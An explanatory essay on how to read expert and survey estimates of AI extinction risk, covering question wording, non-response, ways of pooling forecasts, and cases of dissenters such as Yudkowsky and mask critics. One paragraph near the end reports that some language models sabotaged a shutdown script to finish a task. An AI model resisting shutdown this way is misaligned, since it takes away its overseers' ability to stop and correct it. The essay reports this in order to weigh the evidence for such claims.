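Newspapers quote individuals more often than surveys. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, then told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview, described in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

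These figures are hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Hinton's estimate as about 50%. He may not have changed his mind, because that figure has no ten-year limit and "doom" may include more than everyone dying. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that people use the word for anything from extinction to the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for estimating its probability.

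Some prominent people warn of the risk without giving a number. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has said that developers are playing Russian roulette with humanity, though he presumably didn't mean this as an estimate of one in six.

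The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy give estimates at the extremes, roughly zero and 99% respectively. Collecting such quotations is no substitute for a survey, because people with striking views are more likely to state them and journalists are more likely to print them. Palisade Research, a non-profit group, has published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom speak openly about extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits it approached people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

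### How wording changes the answer

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, some researchers answered a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the 5% median for the general question, which covers that cause and every other. An outcome can't be more likely to come from one cause than from all causes combined, so the narrower wording must have raised the estimates, presumably by bringing a particular scenario to mind. Grace and her colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how they asked.

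Wording had an even larger effect on dates. In the 2024 round, researchers thought machines had an even chance by 2042 of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, they said 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why they are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap was wider in 2023, at more than 69 years. If machine-learning researchers are this inconsistent about their own field, the difference between a 5% and a 10% estimate of extinction risk means little.

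People also leave out part of the question when they report the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes the median as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the AI Impacts question also covered disempowerment, which people could survive. If the typical respondent thought, hypothetically, that extinction made up a quarter of that combined risk, the median for extinction alone would be about 2.5%. That is close to the tournament experts' 3%, so the two groups may hardly disagree.

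The word "catastrophe" causes similar confusion because surveys define it differently. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts who considered 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. AI experts in the tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.35%, but the tournament's definition required the deaths of more than 800 million people.

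Some critics think AI Impacts gets high numbers because it asks about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues this about the 2023 survey. A different team asked thousands of AI researchers to describe their worries in their own words. The team's account, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the researchers' concerns were much more immediate and varied than talk of extinction suggests. Portfolio reports that 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

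Both results can be right, since someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about fake videos. But AI Impacts' own respondents also seem more worried about lesser harms. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% thought AI-generated misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Anyone who took a 10% chance of extinction seriously would rank it above misinformation unless they expected it to come much later. Some respondents probably made up their 10% on the spot because AI Impacts asked for a number.

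Surveys can avoid this by offering words instead of numbers, but then the answers can't be combined, because "very plausible" could mean 5% to one researcher and 60% to another. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% called this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible.

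### The people who did not answer

Nobody knows what the 90% of invited researchers who didn't respond to AI Impacts' survey think. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% when AI Impacts combined the three versions of its question. To illustrate with invented ratios, if researchers who hold this view were three times as likely to reply as those who don't, the true share among everyone invited would be 26%, and the true median would be below 10%. If they were half as likely to reply, the true share would be 68%. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, the share could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

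AI Impacts thinks that employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in its survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew names from. These employees have seen the newest systems, so having too few of them biases the result, but it isn't clear in which direction.

Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a slightly reworded version of the same question from people who had come to hear about AI risk at Harvard. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. An email survey is less selective than an evening event on the subject, but its respondents have still chosen to take part.

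### Mean or median

Suppose five researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 70%. Their median is 10% and their mean is 21%. Averaging their log-odds and converting the result back into a probability gives 5.8%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, while the mean depends mostly on the high ones. If the researcher at 70% moved to 95%, the mean would rise to 26% and the median would stay at 10%. If the researcher at 0.1% moved to 0.001%, the median would stay the same and the mean would still round to 21%, but the log-odds average would fall to 2.4%.

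In the AI Impacts data, the mean is well above the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%, and the full range was 0% to 100%. Answers of 0% and 100% make it impossible to average the log-odds directly, since a single 0% would pull the combined estimate to 0% and a single 100% would pull it to 100%. Anyone using this method would have to replace the zeros with a small number, and the result would depend on which number they chose.

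### What the surveys can show

If AI Impacts' respondents were a random sample, the figure of 51% would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. This margin describes only how well the survey measured what researchers believe. If every AI researcher had answered, the margin would be zero, but they could all still be wrong.

The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* quotes Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, telling New Scientist that the general belief in a risk that isn't tiny is more informative than the exact percentage. She is right that this belief is the firmest result. But it is evidence of danger only to the extent that researchers would have answered differently if AI were safe. In 2024 nobody had built the systems they were asked about, so their answers might have been much the same either way.

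The spread of answers does show that many researchers are badly wrong. A quarter of them said 1% or less, which is odds of at most 1 to 99, and another quarter said 25% or more, which is odds of at least 1 to 3, or 33 times higher. So whatever odds a perfectly informed observer would give, at least a quarter of the researchers gave odds that are too high or too low by a factor of nearly six.

Close agreement wouldn't prove accuracy either. Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the researchers', and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo what people have written. A student who asks several chatbots for the probability may get the same figure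 from all of them and learn little beyond what the published surveys contain.

### Combining two groups

Suppose the student decides to defer to both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller study, whose final medians were 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. This is only an illustration, because the two groups had 11 members each and nobody chose them to represent experts in general. The simplest method is to average the probabilities, which gives 10.1%. The other common method is to average the log-odds:

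Worried group: ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.386

Sceptics: ln(0.0012 / 0.9988) = −6.724

Average: (−1.386 − 6.724) / 2 = −4.055

Odds: e^(−4.055) = 0.0173

Probability: 0.0173 / 1.0173 = 0.017, or 1.7%

The student may also think one group deserves more trust than the other. The table shows the result of giving one group three times the other's weight.

| Weights (worried : sceptics) | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
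|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| 1 : 1 | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 : 3 | 5.1% | 0.45% |

The highest answer is 33 times the lowest, though all the answers come from deferring to the same 22 people. Deferring to experts therefore gives a number only after someone has chosen the groups, the weights and the rule for combining the estimates.

The choice of groups matters as much as the other choices. With equal weights, combining the machine-learning researchers' 10% with the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 5.2% by averaging probabilities and 2.0% by averaging log-odds. Adding the safety leaders' 25% raises these to 11.8% and 5.0%. If the three groups are weighted by number of respondents, the machine-learning researchers get about nine-tenths of the weight, and the average probability is 10%, the same as their own figure. All these combinations also mix forecasts of different outcomes with different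 deadlines.

Whether you use the estimates people gave before or after their discussion makes little difference by comparison. Lewis recommends pooling impressions, so he would presumably prefer the groups' opening medians of 25% and 0.10%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of these is 12.6%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.8%.

### Which rule to use

Averaging probabilities makes sense if you think one group is right but don't know which. If there is a 50% chance that the right figure is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, your probability should be 10.1%. It barely matters how low the sceptics go, since the average would still be 10% if they said 0.0001%. The drawback is that any group with half the weight can keep your estimate above 10% by saying 20%, however poor its reasons.

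Averaging log-odds makes sense if you think both groups are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, with errors as likely to be too high as too low. But the result depends heavily on very small probabilities. If the sceptics said 0.0001%, the combined estimate would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. People are bad at telling such small probabilities apart, as the public's answers to the Forecasting Research Institute showed, and nobody has shown that even superforecasters can distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million on a question like extinction.

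The first description seems to fit the 22 participants better. They still disagreed after their discussions, mainly because they started from different views of how the world changes. One of those views may be roughly right and the other badly wrong, but the truth could also lie between them. Too few questions about extinction have been resolved to test which rule is more accurate.

### Choosing for yourself or fixing a rule in advance

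An outsider who chooses how to weight the two groups could do better or worse than weighting them equally. The groups are so far apart that, when you average log-odds, moving a quarter of the weight from one to the other multiplies or divides the odds by 3.8. If the best weight for the worried group typically differs from one half by 0.25, equal weights typically get the odds wrong by that factor. An outsider whose chosen weight is also typically off by 0.25 does no better, and one whose weight is typically off by 0.4 gets the odds wrong by a factor of about 8.

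Moving only halfway from equal weights towards your own choice is safer. If your choice is typically off by 0.25, and its errors are unrelated to how far the best weight is from one half, moving halfway reduces the typical error in the weight to about 0.18 and the error in the odds to a factor of 2.6. So even a mediocre judge can improve on equal weights by adjusting them a little.

But most people probably adjust too much. Most of the students who picked economists to rely on did no better than if they had averaged them all, even though they got feedback after each period. The student choosing between groups on extinction will get no feedback and probably already has a favourite answer. With three choices to make, the student can easily find a respectable combination that gives that answer.

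A rule fixed in advance makes this harder. Before looking up any estimates, the student could write down which groups to include, give them equal weights and choose how to average them. They could also test the rule on questions about AI that resolve within a year, to see whether it does better than their own choices.

Equal weights are not neutral, however, because the result depends on how you divide people into groups. Listing safety researchers at companies and safety researchers at charities separately doubles the weight of safety research. A fixed rule can also make obvious mistakes, such as combining a survey about disempowerment with one about extinction, or giving a forecast made before ChatGPT the same weight as one made last month. An outsider can spot these problems by reading each question and its date, without judging anyone's arguments, so the rule should allow for them. It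 is much riskier to change the weights because one side's arguments seem better.

The student may not need to settle on one number. A reader who commented on Hanania's article thought that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies. Weighting the two groups equally gives 1.7% if the student averages log-odds and 10.1% if they average probabilities. If they would take the AI safety job at any probability above 1%, they would take it under either method. If they would take it only above 5%, the decision depends on which method they use.

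## Cases of individuals who went against expert opinion

People who think you should judge for yourself often cite someone who was right when the experts were wrong. In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that the continents move. Most geologists rejected the idea for decades, but the continents do move. People remember Wegener because he was right, and have forgotten nearly everyone whose equally bold theory was wrong. So famous cases don't show how often people who disagree with experts are right.

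To find out how often a person is right when they disagree with experts, you would need a list of all their disagreements, written before anyone knew the answers. For each one, the person would write down the experts' view, their own view and what would settle the matter.

### How often a dissenter has to be right

Suppose the expert consensus is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, so you would score 90 by always following it. Someone who dissents on 20 questions and catches all ten of the experts' errors is wrong on the other ten, and so also scores 90. Someone who dissents on eight questions and is right on five of them scores 92. Each correct dissent adds a point and each mistaken one subtracts a point, so dissenting makes you more accurate only if you are right more than half the time when you dissent.

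| Dissents | Correct dissents | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 8 | 5 | 92 |
| 20 | 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 6 | 82 |
| 20 | 2 | 74 |

Someone who dissented on 20 questions chosen at random would get roughly the result in the last row, because the experts are wrong a tenth of the time. The person in the row above is right three times as often when they dissent, which suggests real insight, but they would still be more accurate if they never dissented.

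Lewis compares people with a reputation as good contrarians to venture capitalists. He thinks that, at best, the contrarians' bold guesses are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than right. A venture capitalist can lose money on most investments and get rich from one. But when the goal is accuracy, every question counts the same, so one brilliant dissent can't make up for fourteen bad ones.

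He thinks that when a good contrarian attacks a consensus, you should become less confident in it without switching sides. For example, when the person who is right on six dissents out of 20 disagrees with the experts, the experts are right 70% of the time instead of 90%. If you still give the experts' answer 90% on those questions, your average Brier score will be 0.50. Lowering the 90% to 70% improves your score to 0.42, while giving the dissenter's answer 90% worsens it to 1.14.

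Some of these reputations will also come from luck, a point Lewis credits to the philosopher Will MacAskill. If a thousand people each dissent five times at random, about nine of them will be right at least three times.

### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky opens *Inadequacy and Modesty* with a case of his own, which he admits he picked because it illustrates his view well. He needed an estimate of economic growth in a developed country for a report about how AI might improve itself. He didn't use Japan's, remarking that its monetary policy was deranged. Roughly, he thought the central bank wasn't creating enough money. A friend he calls John asked how he could know this. Japan's growth could be slow for other reasons, such as an ageing population, few women in paid work or heavy regulation.

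Less than a month later, the Bank of Japan got a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that the economy, which had been shrinking, immediately grew by 2.3%, adjusted for inflation. He believed the old policy had cost Japan trillions of dollars.

Barnett (2023) checked these claims against official data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. Japan's economy had not been shrinking before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% that year, but he saw no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over. The bank aimed for 2% inflation but achieved no sustained inflation until 2022. Barnett says that Yudkowsky's evidence for the bank's success was mistaken, but not that the bank was wrong to print more money.

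Yudkowsky got his view from the blog of Scott Sumner, the economist who advises implementing the consensus policy. Sumner still thinks the new policy helped Japan's economy for a time, but he considers "trillions of dollars" excessive. He also argues that Barnett has shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Yudkowsky was therefore probably right that the bank should have created more money, but he seems to have greatly overestimated how much difference it would make.

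Lewis regards the case as a weak example of beating the experts, because the argument came from a recognised economist. Yudkowsky himself mentions that Nobel laureates had also criticised Japan's policy, and that earlier Japanese governments had hinted to the bank that it should print more money. He would agree that he was choosing between experts, since he thinks spotting the right side in an existing dispute takes far less work than finding the answer yourself. But someone who had asked a range of monetary economists might have reached the same conclusion. In a post for Econlib (2017), Sumner later praised Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogue with a central banker, but he was praising a view that Yudkowsky had learned from him.

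The same chapter mentions two of Yudkowsky's failures. John had seen him endorse the writer Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity, which turned out badly. John had also won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster than Yudkowsky expected on certain measures. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky reports losing $25 on a bet that physicists would not find the Higgs boson. He deserves credit for disclosing these failures, but we can't calculate his success rate from a few cases he happened to mention.

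### Garfinkel's review of Yudkowsky's record

By 2022, Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe this century from AI with the wrong goals at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's view out of deference to him. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) therefore collects examples of Yudkowsky's predictions that Garfinkel considered dramatic and overconfident.

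Two of Yudkowsky's early predictions clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive no later than 2010. He expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined that a few programmers in a basement would discover some deep insights and write an AI clever enough to rewrite its own code. The AI would need little computing power and would soon be able to take over the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating the importance of computing power and data. Garfinkel argues that progress since then fits Hanson's view better, although Hanson also praised a project called Cyc that now looks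 like a dead end.

The other examples are harder to judge. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the arguments available then had gaps too large to justify that number, partly because they assumed a very sudden leap in AI's abilities, which many researchers have since come to doubt. But this counts as a mistake only if you agree with Garfinkel about the gaps, and much of the disagreement over AI risk is about whether the arguments are good.

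Garfinkel said from the start that he had cherry-picked the examples. He explained in a later comment that he had read a lot of old documents, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record and used the examples that came to mind first. He also conceded that he had not done enough to support his main claim, that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. Neither a list of failures nor a single success like Wegener's shows how often people who go against expert opinion are right.

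Some readers objected that it was unfair to bring up what Yudkowsky wrote at 20, especially as he has disowned his writing from that period. Garfinkel answered that very few people that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the current one, in that both are confident forecasts of near-term extinction from a technology that doesn't exist yet. The similarity makes the old failure relevant, but a mistake from 1999 is only weak evidence about someone's judgement more than twenty years later.

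Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the most forceful reply. He argued that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, and that most people with better records have never made a big claim. In his view, you should rely on someone like Yudkowsky mainly to learn which ideas to take seriously, and correct for his overconfidence when he gives a number. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but said this was separate from whether his probabilities were accurate. Garfinkel has the stronger argument about accuracy, because someone can be the first to notice a danger and still estimate its size badly.

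Ngo also pointed out that some people publish their own impressions, while others publish their all-things-considered views, which are usually closer to what everyone else thinks. The first group will look more overconfident even if their judgement is just as good. Yudkowsky may be in the first group, and the commenters couldn't agree on what his all-things-considered view was. One guessed about 95%. If the commenters were right that his public numbers leave out other people's views, readers need to account for those views themselves before using the numbers.

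AI has advanced a great deal since Garfinkel wrote, and Yudkowsky's predictions have had mixed results. The strongest systems have come from companies with enormous data centres, and none has taken over the world, though millions of people have used them. This counts heavily against the basement scenario. But AI systems have begun to help build their successors, so a sudden acceleration is still possible.

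Yudkowsky also did well on one forecast. In 2021 he gave at least a 16% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave it 8%. An AI did reach that standard in time, so Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate than those of both the superforecasters and the experts in the 2022 tournament, although he too had thought it unlikely. If you had considered him and Christiano equally good judges of AI progress, this result should move you to odds of about two to one in Yudkowsky's favour.

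His argument that AI systems will resist being switched off also has some experimental support. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models had sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, apparently so they could finish a task. But this may be a quirk of how companies train these models, and it falls far short of showing that AI would kill everyone.

### Face masks in early 2020

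Many people remember masks as a case where amateurs were right and experts were wrong. On 29 February 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told the public on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying they did not effectively protect ordinary people from catching the coronavirus. The World Health Organization said healthy people needed a mask only if they were caring for someone who might be infected.

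Critics such as the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci pointed out that officials were also saying health workers badly needed masks, which made little sense if masks didn't work. Others argued that people without symptoms could be spreading the virus, and that cloth masks were cheap enough to be worth trying before anyone had run a trial. America's public health agency, the CDC, reversed its advice on 3 April, and the World Health Organization followed in June.

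The disagreement over masks was also partly between experts. People in Hong Kong and Taiwan had been wearing masks since the start of the outbreak, and in March the head of China's CDC said that people in Western countries were making a big mistake by not wearing them. The official advice may also not have reflected what officials believed, since they were worried that hospitals would run out of masks. To defer to experts, you need to know what they believe, and you can't always learn that from their public advice.

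Later trials did not settle how much masks help:

- In Denmark, Bundgaard and colleagues followed about 6,000 people and advised half of them to wear surgical masks outside the home. After a month, 1.8% of that half had been infected, compared with 2.1% of the rest. The result was consistent with anything from a 46% reduction to a 23% increase.
- In Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in some of 600 villages, which raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%. Infections with symptoms fell by about 9%.
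- In Norway, Solberg and colleagues asked about half of 4,647 people to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks. Of these, 8.9% reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2% of the others. But people knew which half they were in, which could have affected what they reported.

In 2023 a review by Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical trials, found that wearing masks in the community probably made little or no difference. Many people took this to mean that masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief replied that the review was inconclusive, partly because many people in the trials hadn't worn the masks they were given.

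People still argue about the case because they are judging different claims. Adams was too confident when he said that masks did not protect the public, and the dissenters were right to object. They were probably also right that masks were worth trying, given how little they cost. But some of them expected masks to cut infections dramatically, and the trials don't show that. The dissenters won easily if you count only the official change of advice, but they may have lost if you count the size of the effect. Anyone keeping a list of dissents would have had to choose which claim to judge in March 2020, before seeing which one made the dissenters look good.

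### Early concern about AI

Concern about AI is the most important dissent here, and by far the most successful that Yudkowsky and his allies can claim. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, but in the early 2000s hardly any AI researchers worked on the problem, and many considered it science fiction. As late as 2015, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

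The experts may not have been as dismissive as this suggests. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers and got 29 replies. Assuming that AI reached human level, those who replied gave an average probability of 8% to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as an existential catastrophe. They may have been unusually interested in the subject. Still, Yudkowsky probably differed from mainstream researchers more over how much attention the risk deserved than over whether it existed.

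Many prominent people have since taken up the issue. In January 2015, leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for more work on making AI safe and beneficial. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Holden Karnofsky, who went on to direct large grants to AI safety, had earlier publicly dismissed the issue. He later wrote an analysis of why, and Garfinkel counts this as evidence of good judgement, because changing your mind takes an openness that pioneers may never have had to show.

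Some of this support is weaker evidence than it looks. The people who warned of the risk early also recruited, taught and funded many of those who now agree with them. Hinton and Bengio's support is stronger evidence, since they had spent their careers building neural networks and had little to gain by calling them dangerous. But they changed their minds after AI improved much faster than they expected, so their support doesn't show that the arguments were already strong in 2005.

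The early dissenters have been vindicated on only one of their two claims. Their view that the risk deserved serious attention now has wide support, and even Lewis, who is mostly unimpressed by the record of Yudkowsky's circle, accepts AI as its one big success. They also claimed that extinction is likely, but estimates of its probability still range from well under 1% to above 90%.

Being right that AI extinction risk deserved attention is very weak evidence of being right about how likely extinction is. A 2% chance of everyone dying would be enough to justify serious attention, so someone who said 2% in 2005 and someone who said 99% were equally right that people should look into it. That doesn't help you choose between their estimates. Garfinkel makes a similar point about the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. The first person to take it seriously when others were dismissive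 isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

Someone who had followed the experts in 2005 would have noticed the issue years late. Lewis concedes that deference makes people slow in cases like this, but answers that following dissenters also leaves people open to waves of mistaken enthusiasm, which he thinks are more common than real breakthroughs. He is probably right, though he gives no count of either.

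### What record would prove Lewis wrong

Lewis's judgement that good contrarians are still wrong more often than right has the same weakness, because it rests on his impression of the people he has looked at. The cases in this section fit his judgement reasonably well, but other people picked them, mostly because they were striking.

A dissenter could refute him by publishing 20 yes-or-no predictions that contradict a clear majority of the relevant experts, and getting at least 15 right. Someone who is right only half the time would do that well by luck about 2% of the time, so you would also have to choose the dissenter in advance.

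The predictions would also need to cover different subjects, so that they don't all succeed or fail together. Someone who found four suitable disagreements a year would need five years to make the list, and longer to see how the last predictions turned out.
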